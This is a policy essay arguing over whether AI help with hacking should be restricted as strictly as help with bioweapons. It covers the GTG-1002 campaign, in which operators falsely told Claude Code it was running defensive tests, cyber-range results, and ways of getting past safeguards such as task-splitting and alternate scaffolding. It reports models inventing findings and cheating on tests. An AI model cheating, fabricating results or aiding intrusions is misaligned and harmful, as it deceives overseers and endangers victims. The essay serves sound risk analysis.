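# Autonomy and scale as a reason to restrict AI cyber misuse as strictly as biological misuse

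## Why cyber misuse has been treated more leniently, and the argument from autonomy

Developers of large AI models try to stop people from using them to build biological weapons or attack computer networks, but they have usually been stricter about biology. A member of the public who asks a leading model for detailed help growing a dangerous virus gets a refusal or a general answer without usable steps. Someone who asks the same model to explain how a known software flaw works, or to search a program for flaws, has usually got what they asked for.

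The case for treating cyber misuse more leniently than biological misuse is that hacking tools are already public, attacks need skilled people, and investigators can often trace the attackers. The argument from autonomy and scale is that none of these points holds for attacks by hacking agents. A hacking agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it carries out steps of an intrusion instead of only advising on them. An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer network, together with whatever the intruder does there. An agent's autonomy is the share and kind of decisions in the attack that it makes without a person. If agents need little direction, one operator (the person directing an intrusion) can run many intrusions at once. On this argument, developers should therefore guard against hacking as strictly as they guard against biological weapons.

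Such agents now exist. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and turn them into working attacks without a human directing each step. It is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of two levels at which it promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model's biological abilities below that level.

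### What biology-level safeguards consist of

Biology-level safeguards block dangerous knowledge and help for all users except vetted ones. Several major developers introduced these safeguards in 2025 because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop weapons. Substantial uncertainty remains about how much AI raises the overall risk.

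Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one such system, for the model Claude Opus 4. Its main part is a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that read both sides of a conversation in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic sorted uses of the model into those that were prohibited, those that could be legitimate but relate to weapons, and those that were clearly harmless, then trained the classifiers on artificial examples of each. Slower monitoring systems review conversations afterwards. They perform better than the classifiers but cannot stop a reply. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report ways around the classifiers, which it aims to strengthen within days or weeks of a report. Organisations that pass checks on their legitimacy, security and record of following the rules can get exemptions from particular blocks.

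Anthropic's safeguards aim mainly at universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. They are not meant to withhold single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic chose this focus because the biosecurity specialists it consulted judged that weapons work requires knowledge and skill and often fails, so a model would contribute mostly through repeated help over a long period.

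OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) took a similar approach a month later. The company's models would give the general public high-level explanations but not step-by-step instructions or help with failed laboratory work, even in subjects such as virology and genetic engineering that have ordinary scientific uses. Vetted institutions would get fuller access. OpenAI did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

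The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by the leading developers, lists many known weaknesses of these measures in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Further training on a few harmful examples can undo a model's training to refuse. Filters can miss a harmful project if a user splits it into innocent-looking questions or spreads it over several accounts, and they also block some legitimate science. Classifiers also depend on who runs the model. A provider that hosts a model on its own servers can read and block requests, but a developer can do neither once it has released an open-weight model for anyone to download.

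### How developers have treated cyber requests

In cybersecurity, OpenAI resolved doubtful cases in the user's favour, whereas in biology it had resolved them against the user. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) commits the company to training its models to refuse requests that would enable clear abuse, while keeping them "maximally helpful for legitimate defensive and educational use cases". OpenAI explained that attackers and defenders use the same knowledge and techniques, and that cybersecurity touches almost every field, so it could not rely on restricting knowledge or on vetting users alone. OpenAI wrote this knowing how capable its models had become, since the same statement reports that their scores on capture-the-flag exercises, a kind of hacking puzzle, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November.

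Abuse has been hard to distinguish from legitimate work. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, says the usual policies rely on broad topic bans, the user's stated purpose, or fixed lists of offensive techniques. According to Irregular, such policies can produce inconsistent decisions and obstruct defenders, and they fail when someone splits a harmful task into parts that look harmless.

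During 2026 the leading developers became stricter. Anthropic published the rules that its classifiers apply to cyber requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released that year:

| Class of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, turning a flaw into a working attack, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until the company can limit access to trusted users |
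| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, debugging, analysing malware, education | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Penetration testing, an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses, is everyday work for security professionals, so a general block on it is nearly as strict as the rules for biology. CyberScoop's report on the launch said that Fable 5 drew on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer questions about both cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI made a comparable choice. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the company had limited the released model to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security, and had blocked the creation of exploits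 for the time being. The familiar contrast between strict rules for biology and lenient ones for hacking therefore fits 2025 better than late 2026, at least for these two companies' strongest models. Malware analysis, instruction and much ordinary flaw-finding remain open to the public.

### The three reasons for leniency

Defences of leniency often rely on the concepts of uplift and marginal risk. Uplift is the speed, reach or skill that an attacker gains from a model. Marginal risk is the risk that the model adds to what attackers could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) used marginal risk to test warnings about open models, including an analysis of cybersecurity by Seger and colleagues (2023). That analysis warned of malware in very broad terms, without offering evidence that open models had contributed to any incident or comparing them with what an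 attacker could find on the internet or get from closed models. These omissions do not establish that the marginal risk was small.

One reason for treating cyber misuse more leniently is that attackers already have public tools. Anyone who wants to break into computers can download penetration-testing software and read published descriptions of flaws without using AI. A model that explains a well-known technique therefore gives an attacker almost no additional help, while a refusal withholds the explanation from a defender who needs it. Anthropic applies the same reasoning when it grades the severity of jailbreaks, and illustrates it with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to the flaw that month, when no other tool could find it, Anthropic would rate the jailbreak as serious. A jailbreak that leads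 a present-day model to the same flaw scores zero because every scanner now detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the rating changes because public tools have improved. This reason for leniency therefore applies to a given model only while public tools keep up with it.

One argument for treating cyber misuse more leniently is that causing serious damage takes a skilled operator. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argued that advanced open models add little risk in cybersecurity, partly because an attacker who reuses known exploits has to scan large numbers of systems at random for unpatched ones. Existing defences easily detect such scans, which are arguably less effective than focused attacks by human experts. The strongest version of the argument is that experts who could cause serious harm hardly need a model's help, and that the model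 mainly helps the attackers who can do the least with it.

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that most badly defended organisations escaped attack because nobody with the skill had the time to attack them. Before advanced AI, few steps of an attack ran reliably without human judgement, from choosing the target to moving through an unfamiliar network. Vulnerable companies far outnumbered trained attackers, partly because well-paid software jobs reward the same skills. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Its main case is the American credit-reporting agency Equifax. In 2017, Equifax staff overlooked one old web application while repairing a publicly announced flaw. Chinese state hackers took records on about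 148 million Americans, and the company took 76 days to notice.

Murphy and Stone acknowledge that worms are an old exception to the need for skilled labour at every step of a large attack. These programs copy themselves from machine to machine without an operator's attention. The WannaCry worm of 2017 reached hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, with no AI. However, a worm repeats one fixed method, while the human attacker in Murphy and Stone's account adapts to each network.

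One reason for treating cyber misuse more leniently is that attacks may be traceable, meaning that investigators can establish who is responsible (attribution). Murphy and Stone credit past successes in attribution largely to human attackers' habits in designing exploits, reusing malware and choosing where to launch attacks. Extradition treaties then expose attackers abroad to prosecution. To avoid trouble with other states, governments also put pressure on hackers at home. Rid and Buchanan (2015), whose work Murphy and Stone summarise, treat attribution as a matter of degree, from low to high confidence. Investigators linked even WannaCry to North Korea. If punishment is likely enough to deter attackers, a developer can tolerate more risk when a model receives a request and rely on enforcement afterwards, an approach OpenAI had ruled out for biology.

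### The argument from autonomy

Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Developers restrict help with hacking less strictly than help with biological weapons because hacking tools are already public, attacks need skilled operators, and investigators can trace attacks.
2. Hacking agents that run many intrusions in parallel remove all three reasons.
3. Developers should therefore apply biology-level safeguards to help with hacking.

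A little arithmetic shows why parallel running matters so much. Let *N* be the number of attempted intrusions in a year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm of a success. The expected harm is *N × p × h*, and a model's marginal risk is that product with the model minus the product without it:

ΔR = N₁p₁h₁ − N₀p₀h₀

The argument from public tools is that a model barely changes *p* or *h*. The need for skilled operators and the fear of being caught keep *N* low. In an invented example, attackers without agents make 1,000 attempts, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000, for a total of $2 million. With agents, they make 20,000 attempts. The agents are clumsier, so only 1% succeed, but the total harm is $20 million, ten times as much. A test that measures only how good a model is at a single intrusion would miss this increase. The calculation leaves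 out defenders, who may notice the many clumsy attempts and fix the flaws they exploit, so the growth in *N* does not predict the growth in harm.

Murphy and Stone come close to stating the second step in full. They expect attacks to become cheaper because an operator can hand control to an AI system during an attack. They expect more attackers because a model can coach people without technical training and may later do all the technical work. They also expect attribution to become harder because an agent can devise new exploits instead of reusing old ones, can work around the clock, and can't reveal an operator's habits if it has no information about them. Geopolitical clues also become less useful when groups without state backing can carry out attacks that previously only states could.

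These predictions from 2025 are carefully worded. AI "threatens" to obscure the markers that investigators use, and the authors expect new methods of analysis in time. They also assume, without examining it, that criminals will find models that comply, either by jailbreaking them or by using ones without working safeguards.

They want badly defended organisations to give one executive authority over security, to measure how fast they install updates, and to keep a full list of their systems. They want governments to let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence, to subsidise security audits for small firms, and to invest in defensive technology. They do not draw the conclusion in step 3 or recommend biology-level restrictions on models, so one can accept nearly everything in step 2 and still favour a different remedy.

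### The missing premise

The loss of the reasons for leniency justifies restricting cyber misuse as strictly as biological misuse only if there are no other relevant differences between the two fields. Defenders of the argument have to argue for that as well.

In December 2025 OpenAI defended its approach by citing the overlap between attack and defence, which is not among the three reasons and poses an immediate difficulty for the argument from autonomy. An agent that finds flaws without supervision is as useful to the owner of a network as to an intruder, so greater autonomy leaves the overlap in place and may even make blocking the agent more harmful to defenders. Biological attacks may also differ from cyberattacks in contagion and in how far victims can repair the damage. Some other differences, however, favour stricter rules for hacking models. Murphy and Stone observe that making a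 biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, while a cyber attacker can work from a laptop and needs no goods that a government could easily control. That leaves fewer other barriers to the misuse of a hacking model.

The first step of the argument is also weaker than it looks. Biological weapons need skilled people too, according to Anthropic's advisers, and *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* rated AI as even less useful for bioweapons than for cyberattacks. If the need for skill were enough to justify leniency, it would have justified it in biology as well, yet developers were strict there, and OpenAI pointed to the potential for severe harm. The size of the worst outcome was probably always part of the reason cyber misuse was treated more leniently, and hacking agents do not automatically make that outcome worse.

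### Three conclusions that are often run together

"Treat cyber like biology" can mean that developers should be stricter about hacking than they are now, as strict as they are about biology, or strict in the same way. Each claim needs different evidence. Let *ΔR* be the marginal risk, *e* the share of it that a safeguard prevents, and *C* the burden the safeguard places on legitimate users. The safeguard is worth having when *e × ΔR* is greater than *C*.

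The case for making cyber rules stricter than they are now requires only that the marginal risk has grown enough since the developer set them to justify another safeguard. That could be true even if the three reasons for leniency have only partly weakened, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with biology. Anthropic made a change of this kind in its rules for Fable 5, which block penetration testing but still allow malware analysis.

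Whether to restrict cyber misuse as strictly as biological misuse depends on both the risks of misuse and the harms of restriction in each field. Even if hacking agents created the same marginal risk as biological misuse, looser rules for cyber could be justified, because a block that kept millions of programmers from securing their own software could do far more harm than one that inconvenienced a smaller number of virologists.

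Whether cyber misuse should be restricted in the same way as biological misuse depends on *e*, whether the measures that work in biology also work against intrusions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* gives some reason for doubt. For biology, OpenAI assumes that a would-be attacker needs repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so refusals, blocks and bans hinder the attacker even if a single answer gets through. For hacking, the company assesses whole operations and campaigns, because a user can cause harm by combining individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools. It also guards against agents that break into systems nobody asked them to enter, and vetting customers does little to prevent this because no malicious user is involved. A developer could accept that hacking deserves as much caution as biology and still put most of its effort into monitoring what agents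 do, and less into blocking what they explain.

The order in which a particular model is assessed matters, because each step depends on the one before. The first step is to measure autonomy by the decisions the model makes without a person, since an agent that needs constant correction cannot help an operator attack many more targets. The second is to estimate scale, meaning how many intrusions an operator can run at once given the cost of computing and the attention each intrusion still needs. Only then is it possible to test whether the public availability of tools, the need for skilled operators and the traceability of attacks still limit the risk. Each needs its own test, because a model may overcome one but not another. The next step is to consider the remaining differences from biological misuse. The choice of safeguards comes last, once it is clear which part of the risk has grown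 and how much reducing it would burden legitimate users.

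## Measuring how far a hacking agent works without people

An agent can work alone in one part of an intrusion and depend on a person in another, so anyone who wants to measure its autonomy has to look at each stage separately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to set out the steps of an attack in order, and mentions standard lists such as the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK. In a simplified version, an intruder:

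1. chooses a target;
2. studies it from outside to learn which computers and services it exposes (reconnaissance);
3. gets in, for example by exploiting a flaw or using a stolen password;
4. spreads, by collecting more passwords, gaining wider permissions and moving to other machines (lateral movement);
5. carries out the purpose of the attack, such as copying data, locking files for ransom or stopping machinery.

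Real intruders go back and forth between these stages, and usually try to avoid notice throughout.

### Who does what at each stage

At each stage of an attack, an assessor can record whether a person or the agent chose the target, decided what to do next, corrected errors, and approved the result before the attack continued. The answers often differ between stages. An agent might find a flaw and write a program to exploit it without help, then wait for a person to approve the attack.

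Some kinds of human involvement limit an attacker much more than others. An operator can give an agent a list of a thousand targets, so it matters little whether the agent can choose targets itself. But if the agent gets stuck halfway through each intrusion, the operator has to step in on all thousand.

The percentage of steps an agent completes alone doesn't show when it needs a person. Suppose two agents each carry out 90 of the 100 steps in an intrusion. The first needs a person for ten steps at the start, to choose the target and set up the tools. The second needs a person at ten unpredictable moments, whenever it makes a mistake. Both are 90% autonomous by this measure, but the operator can leave only the first running overnight.

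Success rates can also include runs that had human help. *APT-Agent* (2026) tested an agent against seven network services, ten times each, and reported success in 59 of the 70 runs (84%). A run counted as a failure if it needed more than three human interventions, so a successful run could include up to three. The interventions added no expert knowledge, but the 84% figure does not show how many runs needed no human help.

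### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real attack in enough detail to fill in much of such a record. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to mostly ordinary penetration-testing tools and directed it at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

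| Stage | The agent's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost none | Chose the organisations, and told the model falsely that it was doing defensive tests for security firms |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and catalogued services, for several targets at once | Gave almost no guidance |
| Getting in | Found a flaw, then wrote and tested an exploit (1–4 hours in Anthropic's example, including first steps inside the network) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
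| Spreading | Collected passwords, tested them and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value (2–6 hours in Anthropic's example) | Reviewed the findings and approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |

People's share of the work depends heavily on how it is measured. In the two examples for which Anthropic gives durations, people accounted for between about 1% and 14% of the time. Their share of the actions was probably smaller still, because the system made several requests a second at its busiest. But people made every decision to move from reconnaissance to attack and every final decision about which data to take.

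Critics have doubted the 80–90% figure. Anthropic does not explain what it counted, and it published no logs that would let outsiders check the estimate. The figure covers "tactical" work, which seems to exclude choosing targets, but Anthropic also puts the human share at 10–20% of "total effort", which is a different quantity. It does not say whether either figure includes building the software that ran the agents.

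Anthropic argues that the pace of the requests proves the agent was working autonomously. Pace alone is weak evidence, because a simple scanning program also works faster than any person but makes no real decisions. The example behind the "getting in" row is more persuasive, because the agent went from a first scan to a tested exploit before anyone reviewed its work.

The record has the least detail on how errors were corrected. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic does not say how long the checking took, or whether the minutes in the table include it. If each false claim took up an hour of the operators' time, the campaign needed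 much more human work than the approval times suggest.

The GTG-1002 campaign is good evidence that in 2025 an agent could carry out most steps of an intrusion against real organisations. It does not reliably establish the exact share of the work the agent did, or show that people had become unnecessary.

### Puzzles and single servers

Tests can give a fuller record of an agent's work than an investigator can reconstruct after an attack, but they omit some of the difficulties of real attacks. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. These are easy to mark, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that the agent is given an exact target and that published solutions may have been in the model's training data. Developers also give their agents different tools, so their scores are hard to compare.

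Knowledge tests resemble a real intrusion even less. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports that, on the benchmark CAIBench, models that scored about 70% on security questions scored only 20–40% in multi-step attack-and-defence exercises.

In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 300 servers under more realistic conditions. They chose 30 publicly known flaws that let an attacker run commands on a server remotely, and built ten servers for each flaw. Five ran the flawed service alongside one secure service, and the other five ran it alongside three. The agent received only general security tools and the server's network address. It had to find the vulnerable service and gain control of the server without human help. Success rates ranged from 10.7%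 for the weakest model to 69.3% for the strongest.

Every server in the test had a flaw that an attacker could exploit, so these figures don't estimate how often an agent would break into a real organisation. The test is also narrower than it looks, because its 300 servers contain only 30 different flaws, each on ten servers. A model that knows how to exploit one of these flaws will probably succeed on many of the ten servers that contain it. Luo and colleagues point out that they measured only entry to a single machine, with no active defence and no later stages. Within those limits, the test is clear evidence that an agent can carry out reconnaissance and break in autonomously.

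The strongest models failed mainly because they had inadequate tools or used them badly, rather than because they reasoned poorly. A result therefore describes a model together with its scaffolding, the code, tools and memory built around it so that it can chain many steps together. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that GPT-5 did better than half of the human professionals in the study when it used a scaffolding called ARTEMIS. With OpenAI's Codex it beat only two of them, and with CyAgent it came below every other participant and agent. An assessor who tries only one scaffolding may badly underestimate what an attacker could get from the same model.

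Scaffolding also affected whether the models refused. Some agents refused the task, but the same underlying models did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS. A developer that tests a model only in its own product may therefore overestimate how often the model will refuse in other scaffolds.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which people can test attacks safely. It can cover the later stages that a test on one server leaves out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a series of increasingly difficult ranges:

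| Range | What it simulates | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | A 7-step attack on an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | An attack on a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

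Both ranges tested what an agent could do after gaining initial access to the network. The results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The results for Zero Energy come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, about eight months after AISI first reported that a model had completed The Last Ones.

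Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a cyber range it built with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, a British government agency, reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to complete the range, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

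According to the record, people chose the network and set the goal, and the agents then made the decisions and recovered from their own mistakes. This is much stronger evidence of autonomy than GTG-1002 provides, because no person had to approve or check anything along the way.

The test provides less evidence about whether the models can break in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started as intruders who already had a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results show what the models can do, not what the public can get them to do.

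Zero Energy's network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This could have made the test easier, because the agents had less to navigate, or harder, because they had fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as a lower limit on the models' abilities.

### Why defenders matter

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team monitoring the network and responding. AISI acknowledged that its earlier ranges had even less protection, with no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. An agent in an undefended range can fail conspicuously dozens of times and still succeed, whereas on a defended network somebody might notice an early failure, disable the account and disconnect the machine. The agent would then have to recover from the defenders' actions, which it might not understand.

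Tests by Irregular suggest that agents find it difficult to evade detection, a skill that ranges without defenders don't test. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in 100% of attempts both at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but in only 52% of attempts at evasion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94%, 85% and 51%. These were short, separate tasks, so the 52% does not measure the chance that a security team would miss a whole intrusion. But it is a reason not to assume that an agent that moves easily through an unmonitored network could go unnoticed in a monitored one.

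Researchers have begun to add AI defenders to cyber ranges, including in experiments where agents imitate state hacking groups. How informative the results are depends on how realistic the defenders are, so an assessor needs to know what the defenders could see, how quickly they could act, and whether an alert had any consequences.

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. It solved 86 of 226 challenges, but none in the most difficult group. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. It also exploited a common browser, but only with one of the browser's main protections switched off, so a complete attack would have needed another flaw. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but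 that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

Assessors also have to check how an agent succeeded. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI reported in July 2026 that all five models in a series of cyber tests had tried to cheat, over 475 runs for each model. An agent that succeeds by exploiting a fault in the test hasn't shown that it could do the task elsewhere, so a score is weak evidence of ability until someone has read the logs.

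Records of real attacks avoid most of these problems, because the targets and defenders are real. However, they include only detected attacks, and a provider sees only what its own model did, as Anthropic acknowledges for GTG-1002. An agent that needed less help and attracted less attention would be less likely to appear in them. Records are therefore better evidence than tests of what attackers have used agents for, but worse evidence of what an agent can do without people.

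### How written rules define the autonomy that matters

The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' capability thresholds for hacking, the levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards, typically include versions of two abilities. One is a model's ability to significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is an AI system's ability to carry out an attack from start to finish without human intervention.

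GTG-1002 fits neither description well. The operators belonged to a well-resourced, professionally organised group rather than being non-experts, and they approved the important steps, so the agent did not act without intervention. The Forum observes that most frameworks give little attention to what highly skilled groups could do with AI. A threshold that requires no human involvement can also miss a large increase in scale, because a person who spends five minutes approving an attack can supervise many more attacks than one who carries out every step.

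OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", comes closer to covering such a case. A model reaches it if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-secured targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations.

A model can also reach the higher threshold, "Critical", in two ways. It can find zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them, and turn them into working exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development.

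The Forum's table of these definitions dates from January 2026, but OpenAI repeated the definition of Critical, essentially unchanged, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a statement dated 7 August. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached that level. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it ran as an agent. OpenAI confirmed the rating only on 1 September, after more tests, so it had acted on the August finding as a precaution, before it was sure.

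Outside tests agree only in part. AISI considers that the Zero Energy results support the Critical rating because the models, given a general goal, devised and carried out a complete attack on a hardened network. Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy was hardened but not fully hardened. The definition of Critical does not specify how much protection is enough, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its members have not agreed on what counts as good security practice.

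Meta is more specific about the outcomes it wants to prevent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit research group, quotes three of them. The first is the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best practice, for example by installing every security update and requiring more than a password to log in. The second is the automated discovery and exploitation of serious zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them. The third is widespread economic damage from automated fraud. For all three, Meta considers whether the automated attack would be much cheaper than black-market services, and for the two that involve hacking it also considers speed. That makes its definitions more useful for judging scale than definitions based only on whether an attack is possible.

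Anthropic's position was less definite. The Forum's table lists a threshold for models that significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. This entry is based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the passage METR quotes, Anthropic says that this capability needs investigation and that the exact threshold and safeguards are not yet clear.

California's Senate Bill 53 treats biology and hacking differently. It requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. According to the text that METR quoted in December 2025, a model can contribute to a biological incident by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon, but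 its conduct in a cyberattack counts only if it happens "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

Read literally, the clause on cyberattacks would not cover a model that gave a human hacker expert advice for a billion-dollar attack. It might not cover a campaign like GTG-1002 either, even with much greater losses, unless a court decided that a few minutes of review were not "meaningful" oversight. The requirement of a single incident is also a problem for the argument from scale. A thousand intrusions that cost $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but none would come near the limit on its own.

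The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not make this distinction. In both biology and hacking, it covers models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers or significantly increase the possible impact of attacks. For hacking, it names "attack scaling" as one way a model might do so.

### Two invented models, H and W

The differences between these rules are easier to see with two invented models of equal ability. H is hosted by its provider, and W is open-weight. Once an operator chooses a target and sets a goal, either model makes the other decisions and corrects its own errors without further help or approval. It usually takes over a weakly defended network but usually fails against a well-defended one.

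Real models can come as close to each other as H and W. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compared an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a hosted model that Anthropic had released in June. The two performed about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security measures than earlier ones, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) found that openly available models and ordinary graphics processors were enough to reach the level of hacking ability it measured.

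| Rule | Do H and W meet it? |
|---|---|
| Forum: significant help for non-experts | Probably, if taking over a weakly defended network counts as a sophisticated attack |
| Forum: complete attack without people | Yes, for weakly defended networks; the shared wording does not require a hardened target |
| OpenAI: High | Perhaps, because they may remove a bottleneck to scaling even though they fail against hardened targets |
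| OpenAI: Critical | No |
| Meta: takeover of a company network that follows best practice | No |
| California: unsupervised cyberattack | Only if a single incident could cause enough deaths, injuries or damage |

H and W fall short of the strictest company thresholds because those thresholds depend on how well the target is defended. The argument from autonomy and scale mostly concerns the many badly defended organisations that Murphy and Stone describe, which H and W can already break into. A developer that waited for a model to defeat hardened networks could therefore miss the increase in risk that the argument predicts.

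Both models get the same verdicts because the rules in the table depend on what a model can do or cause, not on whether anyone can intervene. H's provider could ban an operator mid-campaign, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, but W's developer could not.

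## Estimating how many intrusions can run at once

An agent that needs little help lets one operator attack more organisations in the same time. How many more depends on how much money and human attention each attack still requires. Researchers at Microsoft studied that question long before hacking agents existed.

### Why tailored attacks were rare

In 2010 Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain why only a small fraction of the internet's nearly two billion users seemed to fall victim to attacks each year, even though many didn't take basic precautions. His paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, separates attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, which reported on Herley's talk, gives phishing as an example. Once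 the attacker has the equipment, sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million. Other attacks take effort for every target, so an attacker who chooses them reaches far fewer people and has to earn more from each one. The attacker therefore has to look for unusually valuable victims and ignore nearly everyone else.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, put the distinction into symbols. If *C(N)* is the cost of attacking *N* targets, an attack is scalable when doubling the targets adds very little:

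C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

For all other attacks, the cost rises in proportion to *N*. Any attack that an attacker cannot fully automate is in this second group, because even a little work per target adds up. Breaking into company networks by hand is a clear example, since every network is laid out differently. Computer worms avoided this work only by repeating one fixed method.

Florêncio and Herley added, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), that a mass attacker has to make a profit on average across all attempts, including the failures. Suppose 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as a password, and an attacker's software can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens about one account in a million. Most of the careless customers escape because the attacker can't tell in advance who they are, and finding out costs more than their accounts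 are worth.

Agents could make both of these things cheaper: the work on each target, and the research that shows which targets are worth attacking.

### A formula for the attacker's profit

A simple formula shows how much this matters:

profit = N(pg − c) − F

*N* is the number of targets, *p* the chance that an attack succeeds, *g* the attacker's gain from a success, *c* the cost per target, and *F* the fixed cost of preparing the campaign, for example by building the scaffolding. The harm to the victim can be much larger than *g*. The formula simplifies an equation by Florêncio and Herley, which lets the chance of success and the gain vary by victim and includes the chance that a bank or other service blocks the fraud.

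In an invented example, five operators work 200 hours a week between them, and each hour costs $100. An intrusion takes 40 hours by hand. With agents, it takes half an hour of supervision ($50) and $50 of computing.

| | By hand | With agents | With agents, if defenders recognise the method after 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | $4,000 | $100 | $100 |
| Targets in a week | 5 | 400 | 50, if the operators then stop |
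| Chance of success | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected successes | 1 | 20 | 2.5 |
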